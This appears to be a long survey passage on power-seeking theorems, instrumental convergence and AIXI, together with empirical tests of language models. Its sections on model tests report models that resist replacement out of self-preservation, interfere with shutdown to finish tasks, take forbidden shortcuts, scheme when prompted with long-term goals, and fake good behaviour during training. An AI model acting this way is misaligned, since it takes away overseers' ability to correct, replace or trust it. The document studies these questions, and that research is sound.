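### Retargetable decision procedures

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that the counting argument doesn't require optimal choices. One of their examples is a satisficer, which accepts any outcome above a threshold and chooses at random among the acceptable ones. With a threshold of 4, the robot would accept the states worth 10 and 5. Shutdown is one of these in half of the arrangements, and the robot then picks it half the time, so it again shuts down a quarter of the time. A robot that sought the *lowest* reward, or one that ignored rewards and picked a final state at random, would also shut down a quarter of the time.

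Turner and Tadepalli call the property behind these results retargetability. A procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if rearranging its settings can turn any preference for A into a preference for B. Formally, there is a rearrangement φ such that, for every setting θ,

if P(A | θ) > P(B | θ), then P(B | φθ) > P(A | φθ)

If n rearrangements each turn every setting that favours A into one that favours B, without ever producing the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. For the robot that plans perfectly, A is shutdown, B is the three rooms and n is 3. A robot that shuts down regardless of its settings is not retargetable.

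The satisficer and the others may choose badly, but they all choose among final outcomes and then successfully bring one about, which already takes skill. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. The tendency to seek power is capability-invariant for procedures that treat every outcome alike apart from its utility, but the ability to steer towards outcomes at all varies with capability.

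The main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no change to the rewards can make it leave. An algorithm that could explore the next three rooms would be retargetable, because it would stay in the first room if a key there were worth more than a sword further on, and swapping the two values would make it leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far more of the game, should be more retargetable still.

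Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, and suggest that trained agents will tend to seek power in the real world once they reach a certain level of capability. This would make power-seeking a threshold property, but they don't estimate the threshold. They thought the agents of 2022 were safe because those agents couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to resist shutdown.

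They also conjecture that if a procedure converges to one that tends to seek power, it will have the same tendency after some finite amount of computation. This would extend the theorem from the ideal planner to machines that people could build. But they haven't proved the conjecture, and it doesn't specify how much computation would be enough.

### What counts as one outcome

The counts also depend on what an agent's goals are about. Suppose a player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If rewards attach to the moves themselves, only one in five arrangements of the rewards favours climbing down, so most agents die. If rewards attach to the final screen, most arrangements favour climbing down, because survival leads to many more screens. As with coherence over whole histories, the prediction depends partly on what we decide the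 agent can care about.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases an objection on this kind of choice. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had nine states and the robot still had three rooms, the robot would go to Dreamland three-quarters of the time, according to the counting argument. Developers could then solve the problem by giving their agents a large enough Dreamland.

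A defender of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are all similar and would value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but thinks accepting it means giving up the counting argument, because if nine states can count as one, then shutdown being a single state is little evidence of how attractive it is.

Restricting the reward functions seems to save the argument, but it requires a premise about which differences between outcomes matter to the agent, and we can't get that premise from the environment alone. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem allows such restrictions, and part of their analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge* considers only rewards for the items a player holds. A thousand empty rooms would not attract such a player. If all nine Dreamland states must have the same reward, the robot goes there only a quarter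 of the time.

### Ranking positions by power

Tarsney uses a more general setting, in which agents maximize expected utility in any finite decision tree and their goals need not be rewards added up over time. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance, rules out no region of possible utility functions, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything.

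Each position in a tree gives the agent a set of lotteries it could bring about. Tarsney defines four ways position X can be more powerful than position Y, and proves how each affects a random agent's choice between them.

| Relation | X is more powerful than Y if | A random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | is more likely to choose X than Y |
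| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside X's set, with room for improvement in every direction | chooses X with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose X as Y |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | is more likely to choose X than Y |

Survival is roughly a case of inclusion, because an agent that stays on can usually get the same result as shutting down by doing nothing. Free information is another case, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money and computing power are closer to interiority, to the extent that they help with every goal.

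Permuted inclusion guarantees less because extra options may be useless. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/2 and outcome 2 a probability of 1/3. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, one that gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2, and one that gives them 1/6 and 2/3. Outcome 3 always has a probability of 1/6. Despite the extra lottery, an agent goes down only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, which is true half the time.

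In most real choices, each option closes off something that another leaves open, so inclusion and interiority will rarely rank the options. The two permuted relations rank more pairs of positions but still leave many unranked. Tarsney proves that no measure can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. His proof compares two kinds of power over three outcomes. A *veto* lets the agent eliminate one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. A *boost* lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each.

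| Utilities of the three outcomes | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0 and 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The first agent is easy to please and mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, so it chooses the veto. The second is hard to please and chooses the boost. The agents' goals aren't fixed in advance here, so a ranking of the two options has to work whether most agents are easy or hard to please. Ranking the veto higher gives the wrong prediction if most are hard to please, ranking the boost higher does so if most are easy to please, and ranking them equally does so in both cases.

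The prediction holds again if we know more about the goals. If the best outcome has a utility of 1, the worst 0 and the middle one u, the agent prefers the veto whenever u is above 1/3. This happens two-thirds of the time if the utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

Predictions also improve when one option offers *near-absolute power*, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. To see why, let the boost raise the chosen outcome to a probability p, with the remainder split equally between the other two. For p between 1/2 and 1, the share of these random agents that prefer the boost to the veto is

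2 − 1/p

This is a third when p is 0.6, three-quarters when p is 0.8 and 98% when p is 0.98. At p = 1, the agent can choose its favourite outcome, and no alternative has a higher expected utility. Tarsney argues generally that expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive as absolute power.

How much control an agent could gain depends on its surroundings as well as its capability. A system that might achieve almost anything in an empty building might achieve very little in a city full of equally capable rivals. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be a poor guide to behavior when an agent has such rivals, because seeking power then carries risks and closes off options such as a quiet private life.

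How much risk an agent should take to gain power depends on its current prospects too. An agent that values near-absolute power at 0.99 and a failed attempt to gain it at 0 should accept a risk of failure of up to about 9% if it values its present situation at 0.9, and up to about 70% if it values that situation at 0.3. The instrumental-convergence thesis is therefore about an agent in a particular situation, and testing the same agent in a different situation could give a different result.

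### From usefulness to pursuit

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. He also warns against making the claim true by definition, which happens if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, because power is then useful by definition.

According to Thorstad's summary, Gallow found that superintelligent agents may favour keeping their options open, but argued that disempowering humanity might reduce those options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Preferring to have options is also different from preferring to make them as secure as possible.

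Tarsney replies that his simplest results are elementary but still informative. If one position is more powerful than another in the sense of interiority, every expected utility maximizer that isn't indifferent to everything will accept *some* risk to reach it. This answers the charge of triviality but doesn't establish how large a risk agents would accept, which is what matters for predicting whether they would resist people.

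Thorstad, like Gallow, separates Bostrom's thesis into a claim about usefulness, which he calls *Goal Realization*, and a claim about what agents will do, which he calls *Goal Pursuit*. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

This example counts against inferring that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful. It is less of a problem for the theorems themselves, because a reward function covers everything an agent values, including its scruples. It can assign very different rewards to the state of having stolen money and the state of having earned it. We don't yet know how many of the agents that people build will have such scruples.

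Thorstad also argues that predictions of catastrophe need a much stronger claim, which he calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: that agents would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Turner and colleagues prove results about avoiding shutdown, which an agent could do for a harmless reason, such as saving whales. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

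An agent can seek power without taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, several friends order a pizza, and each would go along with any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. But Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. A system that resists its operators' attempts to switch it off is in that position, at least with respect to the switch.

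In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a conditional version of Goal Pursuit. He expects systems to have incentives to seek power by default if they plan, understand their strategic situation and pursue problematic objectives. This makes the claim depend on both capability and goals. Thorstad replies that a small fault in the goals isn't enough, since a system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned but has no obvious reason to disempower anyone. Carlsmith himself considers the possibility that training systems not to seek power may not be very hard if developers make an effort to do so, and human evolution involved no such effort.

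### Which goals training makes likely

Thorstad's deepest objection is that an agent acts on the values it has. Facts about what it would do with rearranged values are what he calls motivationally inert, meaning they don't directly affect its behaviour. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to choose it.

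Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer a partial answer by modeling training. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as the goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and they assume the agent learns one of these goals. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that when the agent faces a new situation in which it can choose whether to shut down, it is likely to avoid shutdown.

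The robot example illustrates why the situation has to be new. If training never involved shutdown or any of the rooms, all four rewards are still undetermined and the original count applies. Suppose instead that training has fixed the reward for shutdown at 0.9, while the rewards for the rooms are still independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Shutdown is best if all three rooms have rewards below 0.9, and the probability of that is 0.9³, or about 73%. With 10 rooms the probability is 35%, and with 99 rooms it is about 0.003%. An agent trained to accept shutdown could therefore stop accepting it as it became capable enough to discover more alternatives.

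This calculation assumes that training leaves the rewards for unfamiliar states independent of each other. If the robot has learned a general aversion to resisting its operators, every room it can reach only by resisting will have a low reward, however many rooms there are. Thorstad expects intelligent systems to learn general values of this sort, even from imperfect training. Krakovna and Kramar narrow the set of goals to those compatible with training, but predicting the agent's choice still requires an assumption about which of those goals training tends to produce.

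*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to expect training to favour dangerous goals. A system with a broad misaligned goal may behave well during training because it predicts that its supervisors would penalize bad behaviour. The good behaviour earns high rewards, so training reinforces the misaligned goal behind it. This could happen only in a system capable enough to understand that people are supervising it, so the same training process might affect the goals of weak and strong systems differently. The argument assumes that the system already has a misaligned goal, so it doesn't show that such goals are common.

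Turner came to doubt another link between the theorems and trained systems. In a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, he argued that capable learning algorithms don't necessarily produce agents that try to maximize reward. Rewards change the network during training and so affect how it behaves in new situations, but the agent may not pursue reward there. If so, a theorem about what is optimal for most reward functions doesn't directly predict what a trained agent will do.

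Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this problem and suggest a way around it. They speculate that training a capable agent on different rewards would still give it different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Retargetability would then be a property of the training process, and the counting argument could apply to the goals that training produces. Researchers could test this premise by training copies of the same system on different rewards and checking whether the copies pursue correspondingly different outcomes in new situations.

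## Instrumental goals in tests of language models

The power-seeking theorems show what follows from an agent's assumed goal. Nobody has a list of a language model's goals, so researchers who want to observe instrumental convergence need to identify a goal the model is pursuing and a means that would help achieve it. They also need evidence that the model chose the means for that reason, which is the hardest part. A model that resists replacement might be misunderstanding its instructions, playing a part the prompt suggested, or imitating the way people write about death.

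A good way to separate these explanations is to change only whether the means is useful. The patient coffee robot disables its switch and the impatient one doesn't, because only the patient one gains by it. A robot that imitated stories about robots would treat the switch the same way in both cases. Even then, a positive result shows only that the model can choose a means to one goal. Researchers would find convergence only if models chose the same means for many different goals.

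### Stated wishes to survive

The simplest test is to ask a model about its goals. Perez and colleagues did this in 2022 with models of several sizes, using questions that other language models had written. However, the answers depend on how developers have trained models to talk about themselves. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) argue that safety training can teach a model to deny any wish to survive without changing what it does.

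Later work found that the answers also change with reasoning and prompting. According to *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny a preference for survival when it answered immediately. It expressed one more often when it reasoned for longer, though it often questioned whether the preference was real. Most models' answers changed little with longer reasoning. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that extended prompts produced more self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, and explains that the models were reproducing how humans write about survival.

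Imitation could also explain some actions. Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California in which models acted to preserve other models, perhaps because they had learned the human habit of protecting others. Preserving another model doesn't obviously help a model with its own task, so imitation seems more plausible here than instrumental reasoning.

### Written scenarios

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether training a language model with reinforcement learning, which rewards some of its outputs, makes the model more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The paper's benchmark, InstrumentalEval, contains 76 scenarios on subjects such as shutdown, self-copying and deception. The model writes a response to each scenario, and a second model judges whether the response shows instrumental reasoning.

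Some of the scenarios encourage the behaviour they are meant to detect. In one, the model is organizing a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt. The prompt asks it to include any steps that people might not notice straight away, so a model that proposes covert steps is doing what it was asked to do.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, used the benchmark to measure how much a short addition to the prompt changes the results. One addition encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act, and another forbade deception, resistance to shutdown and similar behaviour. The study tested Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, each in a base version, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason at length. The larger instruction-following model gave instrumental responses 82% of the time with the first addition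 and 3% with the second. The gap between the two additions ranged from 35 to 79 percentage points across the six models and was smallest in the base models, which were not trained to follow instructions.

These gaps show that the models obey prompts, but they reveal little about instrumental choice, because the additions to the prompts referred directly to the means. A model asked to preserve its ability to act can do so without working out why that would be useful. A test of instrumental choice has to give the model a goal and leave it to find the means.

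*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the same scenarios to test 16 copies of one model, saved at different points in its training. The model was OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The last stage of its training was reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems.

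| Stage of training | Instrumental responses |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate ended at less than half its starting level, which is evidence that reinforcement learning does not always strengthen instrumental tendencies. The overall fall is fairly reliable. Between the first copy and the last, 13 scenarios went from an instrumental response to a non-instrumental one and 3 went the other way, a split that would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The peak at step 200 is less certain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the responses at that step, compared with 88% for the final model.

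The researchers also limited each response to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. If the later copies reasoned for longer, this limit could have cut off more of their responses before they described a plan. The rate would then have fallen for a reason unrelated to the model's goals.

### Changing the model's role

Migliarini and colleagues looked for self-preservation in models' decisions instead of their statements. They told a model that it was a deployed system and asked whether to replace it with a newer one that had better benchmark scores. They then told the same model that it was the newer system and gave it the same scores. A model showed self-preservation if it chose to keep the old system in the first role and to install the new one in the second. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models did this more than 40% of the time.

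The self-preservation rate had little to do with capability, as measured by the science test GPQA. Mistral Nemo scored 35% on GPQA and Grok 4 Fast scored 86%, but their self-preservation rates were 77% and 78%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 83% on GPQA and had a rate of 3.5%. Across all 23 models, the correlation in the published figures is about −0.2, which is too weak to distinguish from no relationship. The rate also differed between successive releases from one company, at 20% for GPT-5.1 and 61% for GPT-5.2.

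Reasoning reduced the bias, the opposite of its effect when researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 about survival. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 86% to 42% with reasoning switched on. But Migliarini and colleagues found that models reasoning at length sometimes recognized the test, so the models may have worked out which answer the researchers wanted.

A model could also fail this test by arguing for whichever side it is given, as a lawyer does. The results don't fit that explanation perfectly, because such a model would exaggerate in both roles, whereas the most biased models departed from a neutral observer's judgement mainly in the deployed role.

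The scenarios don't give the model a goal that replacement would hinder. The newer system would presumably do the company's work better, so keeping the old one wouldn't serve the company's goals. The bias could therefore make models harder to replace without being instrumental. A low rate of bias doesn't prove good judgement. In tests with real model names and benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with lower scores.

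### Taking away the reason for a shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the coffee-robot comparison. Ten models attempted seven computer tasks in a simulated workplace. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as using another team's budget. Each model attempted each task three times under each set of conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%.

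| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden but useful | 4 |
| The same, with the task described as critical | 4 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

The two conditions with a permitted shortcut are the most informative. The rules were the same in both, but models almost never took the shortcut when it didn't help. Imitation alone would not obviously produce this difference. Describing the task as critical had no effect, which is also evidence against role-play, since a model acting out a drama should respond to higher stakes.

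The evidence for convergence is weaker. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 shortcuts, whereas a general tendency to gather resources or avoid shutdown should appear more evenly across the tasks. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of strategic planning against users. They confirmed a task-directed shortcut in 83 cases, and in 74 of these the model had tried the official procedure first.

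Leading models from different companies took shortcuts at very different rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro took them in 16.7% of its runs and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash in 17.3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Lack of skill doesn't explain the low rates, because models completed 99% of the tasks when the official procedure was open.

### Goals supplied by the prompt

Mia Hopman, Jannes Elstner and colleagues reported in March 2026 that models almost never schemed, or covertly pursued a goal, in four realistic settings. Prompts designed to encourage independence and goal-directedness could raise the rate sharply, but prompts taken from real products rarely did. In *SchemeArena* (2026), adding an explicit long-term goal to the prompt brought the rate to between 74% and 81% in all four models for which it gives figures. The paper also calls these goals instrumental, so some prompts may have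 directly assigned the model an instrumental goal, as Hoscilowicz's did.

These results are compatible with the theorems, since a model in ordinary use may have no goal that outlasts its current task. Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. If goals come from the prompt, operators can use the prompt to tell the model to put obedience first. But a model that concludes in each session that avoiding shutdown would help with its task could behave much like one with a permanent survival drive. Operators would also struggle to list in advance every harmful way a model might pursue its task.

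*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) found that some models interfered with a shutdown to finish a task, though other researchers attribute much of this behaviour to unclear instructions about which order took priority. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seem to have done this mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

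### Model size and a possible threshold

Several of these studies compared smaller and larger models from the same family. Each study used its own measure, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Models | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoscilowicz, encouraging prompt | Qwen3 Instruct, 4B and 30B | 71.8% | 81.7% |
| Hoscilowicz, encouraging prompt | Qwen3 Thinking, 4B and 30B | 81.7% | 73.2% |
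| Hoscilowicz, forbidding prompt | Qwen3 Instruct, 4B and 30B | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| Hoscilowicz, forbidding prompt | Qwen3 Thinking, 4B and 30B | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Alparslan and colleagues, final models | OLMo-3 Think, 7B and 32B | 11.8% | 22.4% |
| Migliarini and colleagues | gpt-oss, 20B and 120B | 54.8% | 51.5% |
| *SchemeArena*, long-term goal | Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 81.2% | 79.1% |

The differences have no consistent direction, and most are small. With the forbidding prompt, the two Qwen3 Instruct rates are 3 and 2 responses out of 71, and Hoscilowicz warns against interpreting gaps of a few percentage points. The OLMo-3 gap is larger: only the larger model gave an instrumental response in 13 scenarios, and only the smaller one did in 5. However, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in ten.

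Prompting and training had much larger effects than size. Adding a sentence or two to the prompt changed one Qwen3 model's rate by 79 points, and the smaller OLMo-3 model's rate fell by 34 points during reinforcement learning. The evidence so far suggests that the rate depends mainly on prompting and training and does not rise reliably with size. The results for coherent preferences are similar: Mazeika and colleagues found a clear trend over a wide range of models, but later studies often found that training mattered more.

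There may still be a threshold, and these models may already be past it. Current models can follow a scenario in which they have an off-switch and being off would interfere with their goals. Arbital's threshold for resisting shutdown requires roughly this knowledge. Models above that threshold could still take shortcuts at rates from 0 to 17%, depending on their goals and training. To locate the threshold, researchers would have to also test much weaker models and check separately whether each one understands that the means would help it reach its goal.

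There could also be a higher threshold at which models begin to carry goals from one task to the next. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues add that the dynamics the theory predicts may emerge only in more capable systems, and that researchers may be unable to run realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviours responsibly.

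## Guarantees in the limit for AIXI and logical induction

Researchers who can't safely run realistic tests of the most capable systems can still define an ideal agent mathematically, prove what it does, and treat real systems as approximations to it. The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It combines expected utility maximization with a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s.

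### A predictor that considers every program

Solomonoff's predictor reads a string of 0s and 1s and estimates the probability that the next symbol will be a 1. It gives every computer program that could have produced the string so far a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. It averages the programs' predictions using these weights. If only two programs were left, a 10-bit one that continues with a 1 and a 12-bit one that continues with a 0, the predictor would put the probability of a 1 at 80%.

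Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, restates a theorem he published in 1978 about how accurate this is. Suppose a process with computable probabilities generates the string. The predictor's error at each step is the difference between the probability it gives to a 1 and the true probability. However long the string is,

expected total of the squared errors ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

where K is the complexity of the process, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Solomonoff's own formula has −ln w in place of K ln 2, where w is the weight of the process in the predictor's average, and he notes that the two are approximately equal. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, accordingly states the bound only up to an additive constant.

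If K is 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347. Every error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 34,700. For a deterministic process, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a tighter bound, in which the unsquared errors add up to at most K ln 2. That is about 693 for 1,000 bits, so at most about 6,900 errors can exceed 0.1.

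Neither bound determines when the errors occur. Solomonoff concludes from his theorem that the errors on individual symbols must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of symbols so far, but a finite total doesn't require this at every step. The *Treatise* claims only that the error is below 1/n at all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

Suppose a string consists of a trillion 0s followed by 1,000 random bits. Its shortest program needs about 1,000 bits for the random part and a few more for the rest. The predictor soon becomes almost certain that the next symbol is 0, and is right for nearly a trillion steps. On average, no predictor can do better on the random bits than to give each a probability of one half, which adds 0.25 to the total per bit, or 250 altogether. The theorem holds even though nearly all of the error comes after a trillion steps of almost perfect prediction.

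Solomonoff describes a similar case, in which someone asks a system about algebra until its errors are small and then switches to linguistics. The errors return, because a process that can answer questions on both subjects has a much higher K. Anyone who knew K could calculate how much error might remain, but Solomonoff points out that we normally don't know K.

This guarantee is stronger than most limiting properties because it gives a numerical bound on the total error, rather than only establishing that the error will vanish. But it applies only to a predictor that can run every program, so it still holds only in the limit of unlimited computation.

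### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI extends the same idea to an agent whose actions affect what happens next. At each step it acts, then receives an observation and a reward. The programs it considers are possible environments, which take in its actions and put out observations and rewards. AIXI's next action is the first action of the policy p that maximizes

sum over q of 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q)

Here q is any program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards AIXI has received so far, given its actions. Its length in bits is ℓ(q), and V(p, q) is the total reward that policy p would collect from now until the end of AIXI's lifetime if q were the environment. AIXI is therefore an expected utility maximizer whose utility is total reward and whose probabilities come from program length.

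For example, suppose two programs fit the history and AIXI has one step left. In the 10-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. In the 13-bit program, the left button gives 0 and the right button gives 5. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the left button scores 8 × 1 = 8 and the right button scores 1 × 5 = 5. AIXI therefore presses the left button. If the right button gave 10 in the longer program, AIXI would press that instead.

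No machine can carry out this calculation in full. Ruling out a program requires establishing that it will never produce the observed history, and some programs run forever without producing anything. No general method can identify all of these, for the same reason that no program can decide whether every other program will stop. Hutter argued that an algorithm could make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, although nobody could tell when it had settled. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that even this may be possible only if one accepts a small error.

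Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl. It considers only programs at most l bits long that use at most t steps of computation per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. AIXItl admits a program only if there is a proof, up to a certain length, that the program's estimate never exceeds its true expected reward. It then takes the action output by the program with the highest estimate.

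AIXItl's computation for each action takes time proportional to 2^l × t. With l at 100 bits (less than 13 bytes), there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs to run. A computer running 10¹⁸ of them every second would take about 40,000 years to choose one action. Hutter expects the search for proofs, which AIXItl does once at the start, to take much longer.

AIXItl has a guarantee for every finite program length l and time limit t. Measured by proven claims about performance, it does at least as well as any program within those limits that can justify its own claims. The guarantee doesn't cover programs that act well without a short proof that they do. Hutter acknowledges this limitation, which presumably applies to today's neural networks.

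*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) introduced the first approximation of AIXI that could run in practice. It replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models, which predict the next symbol from the most recent ones, and exhaustive planning with a random sample of possible futures. The paper reported encouraging results on a range of test problems with chance and hidden information. This showed that AIXI could inspire a practical design, but AIXI's theorems don't automatically apply to that design, because they depend on the full set of programs.

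### From prediction to action

Hutter showed that no agent, including AIXI, can have a bound like Solomonoff's on how much reward it loses while it learns. His example has two possible environments. In one, choosing 0 as the first action leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and choosing 1 leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. In the other, the actions have the opposite effects. Both environments have very short programs, but any agent that doesn't know which one it is in can lose all later reward on its first move.

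A predictor can learn from its mistakes because they don't change the string, but an agent's mistakes can change what it is able to do afterwards. Hutter therefore gave other grounds for regarding AIXI as "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". One was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He also ranked agents' intelligence by their expected reward when environments are weighted by program length, and AIXI comes first in this ranking by construction.

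In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) undermined both arguments. They proved that *every* policy is Pareto optimal when the environments include all the computable ones. For any policy, some environment rewards it and punishes whatever a rival does differently, so no rival can do as well in every environment. Pareto optimality therefore holds at every level of capability but is uninformative, like the fact that every agent maximizes some utility function.

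The ordering by intelligence depends on the programming language. A program that is short in one language can be long in another, and AIXI's prior, the weights it starts with, depends entirely on program length. Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI depends "slightly" on the choice of language.

### A prior that AIXI never outgrows

Leike and Hutter's main example is the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button, there is an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They construct a language in which this environment has a very short program and therefore a very large weight.

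Suppose rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, and the prior gives the threatening environment a probability of about 99%. Departing from the policy then has an expected value of less than 0.01, even if it would lead to the best possible future in the environment without the threat. AIXI will keep pressing the left button as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It can't learn from experience whether the threat is real, because both environments look the same to an agent that never departs from the policy.

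The rigged language doesn't need to be very different from an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculate that a prior this dogmatic makes ordinary programs only about 7 bits longer. Those extra bits would raise the bound on total squared error for Solomonoff's predictor by about 2.4, but a change this small can lead AIXI to make bad decisions for its whole lifetime.

In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI will follow that policy and do worse than random guessing. A version of AIXI that cares only about the next reward avoids this, because a threat about the distant future can't influence it. As with the coffee robot, an ideal agent's behavior depends on how much weight it gives to later rewards.

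*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction to a wider range of Bayesian agents, which start with a prior and update it on evidence. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. If agents are scored with a prior other than AIXI's own, AIXI can score near the bottom of the scale, and an agent that does nothing can score near the top.

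Defenders can reply that nobody would choose such a strange language. Leike and Hutter agree that their languages are unnatural, but point out that attempts to define a natural one have failed. Requiring a language to be easy to translate into some standard language doesn't help, because someone still has to choose the standard.

Even with unlimited computation, an agent with a bad prior may achieve its goals less often than a simple machine does, so anyone who argues that sufficiently powerful systems will behave like AIXI also has to argue that they will have a reasonable prior. Training presumably removes many bad priors, since it would change or discard a model that scored worse than chance. But it can't correct a false belief about actions that the system never tries.

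### Exploration and optimality in the limit

AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour. Its estimate of future reward under the policy it follows converges to the true value. It may never learn how much reward other policies would have produced, because trying them can mean giving up more reward than AIXI expects to gain by finding out.

This can happen without a strange prior. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) notes that Bayesian agents can miss the best policy even with finitely many deterministic environments, each given positive weight. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The first pull of a second lever either makes that lever give 1 every time from then on or breaks the machine for good. An agent that thinks the machine has a 60% chance of breaking values the second lever at 0.4 per pull, so it never pulls it. If the second lever would in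 fact have given 1, the agent misses out on an extra 0.5 at every step forever, even though its choice was reasonable given its beliefs.

The paper's remedy is optimism, which means acting as though the most favourable environment that fits the evidence is the true one. An optimistic agent pulls the second lever straight away. If the lever pays, the agent has found the best policy, but if the machine breaks, the agent earns nothing from then on.

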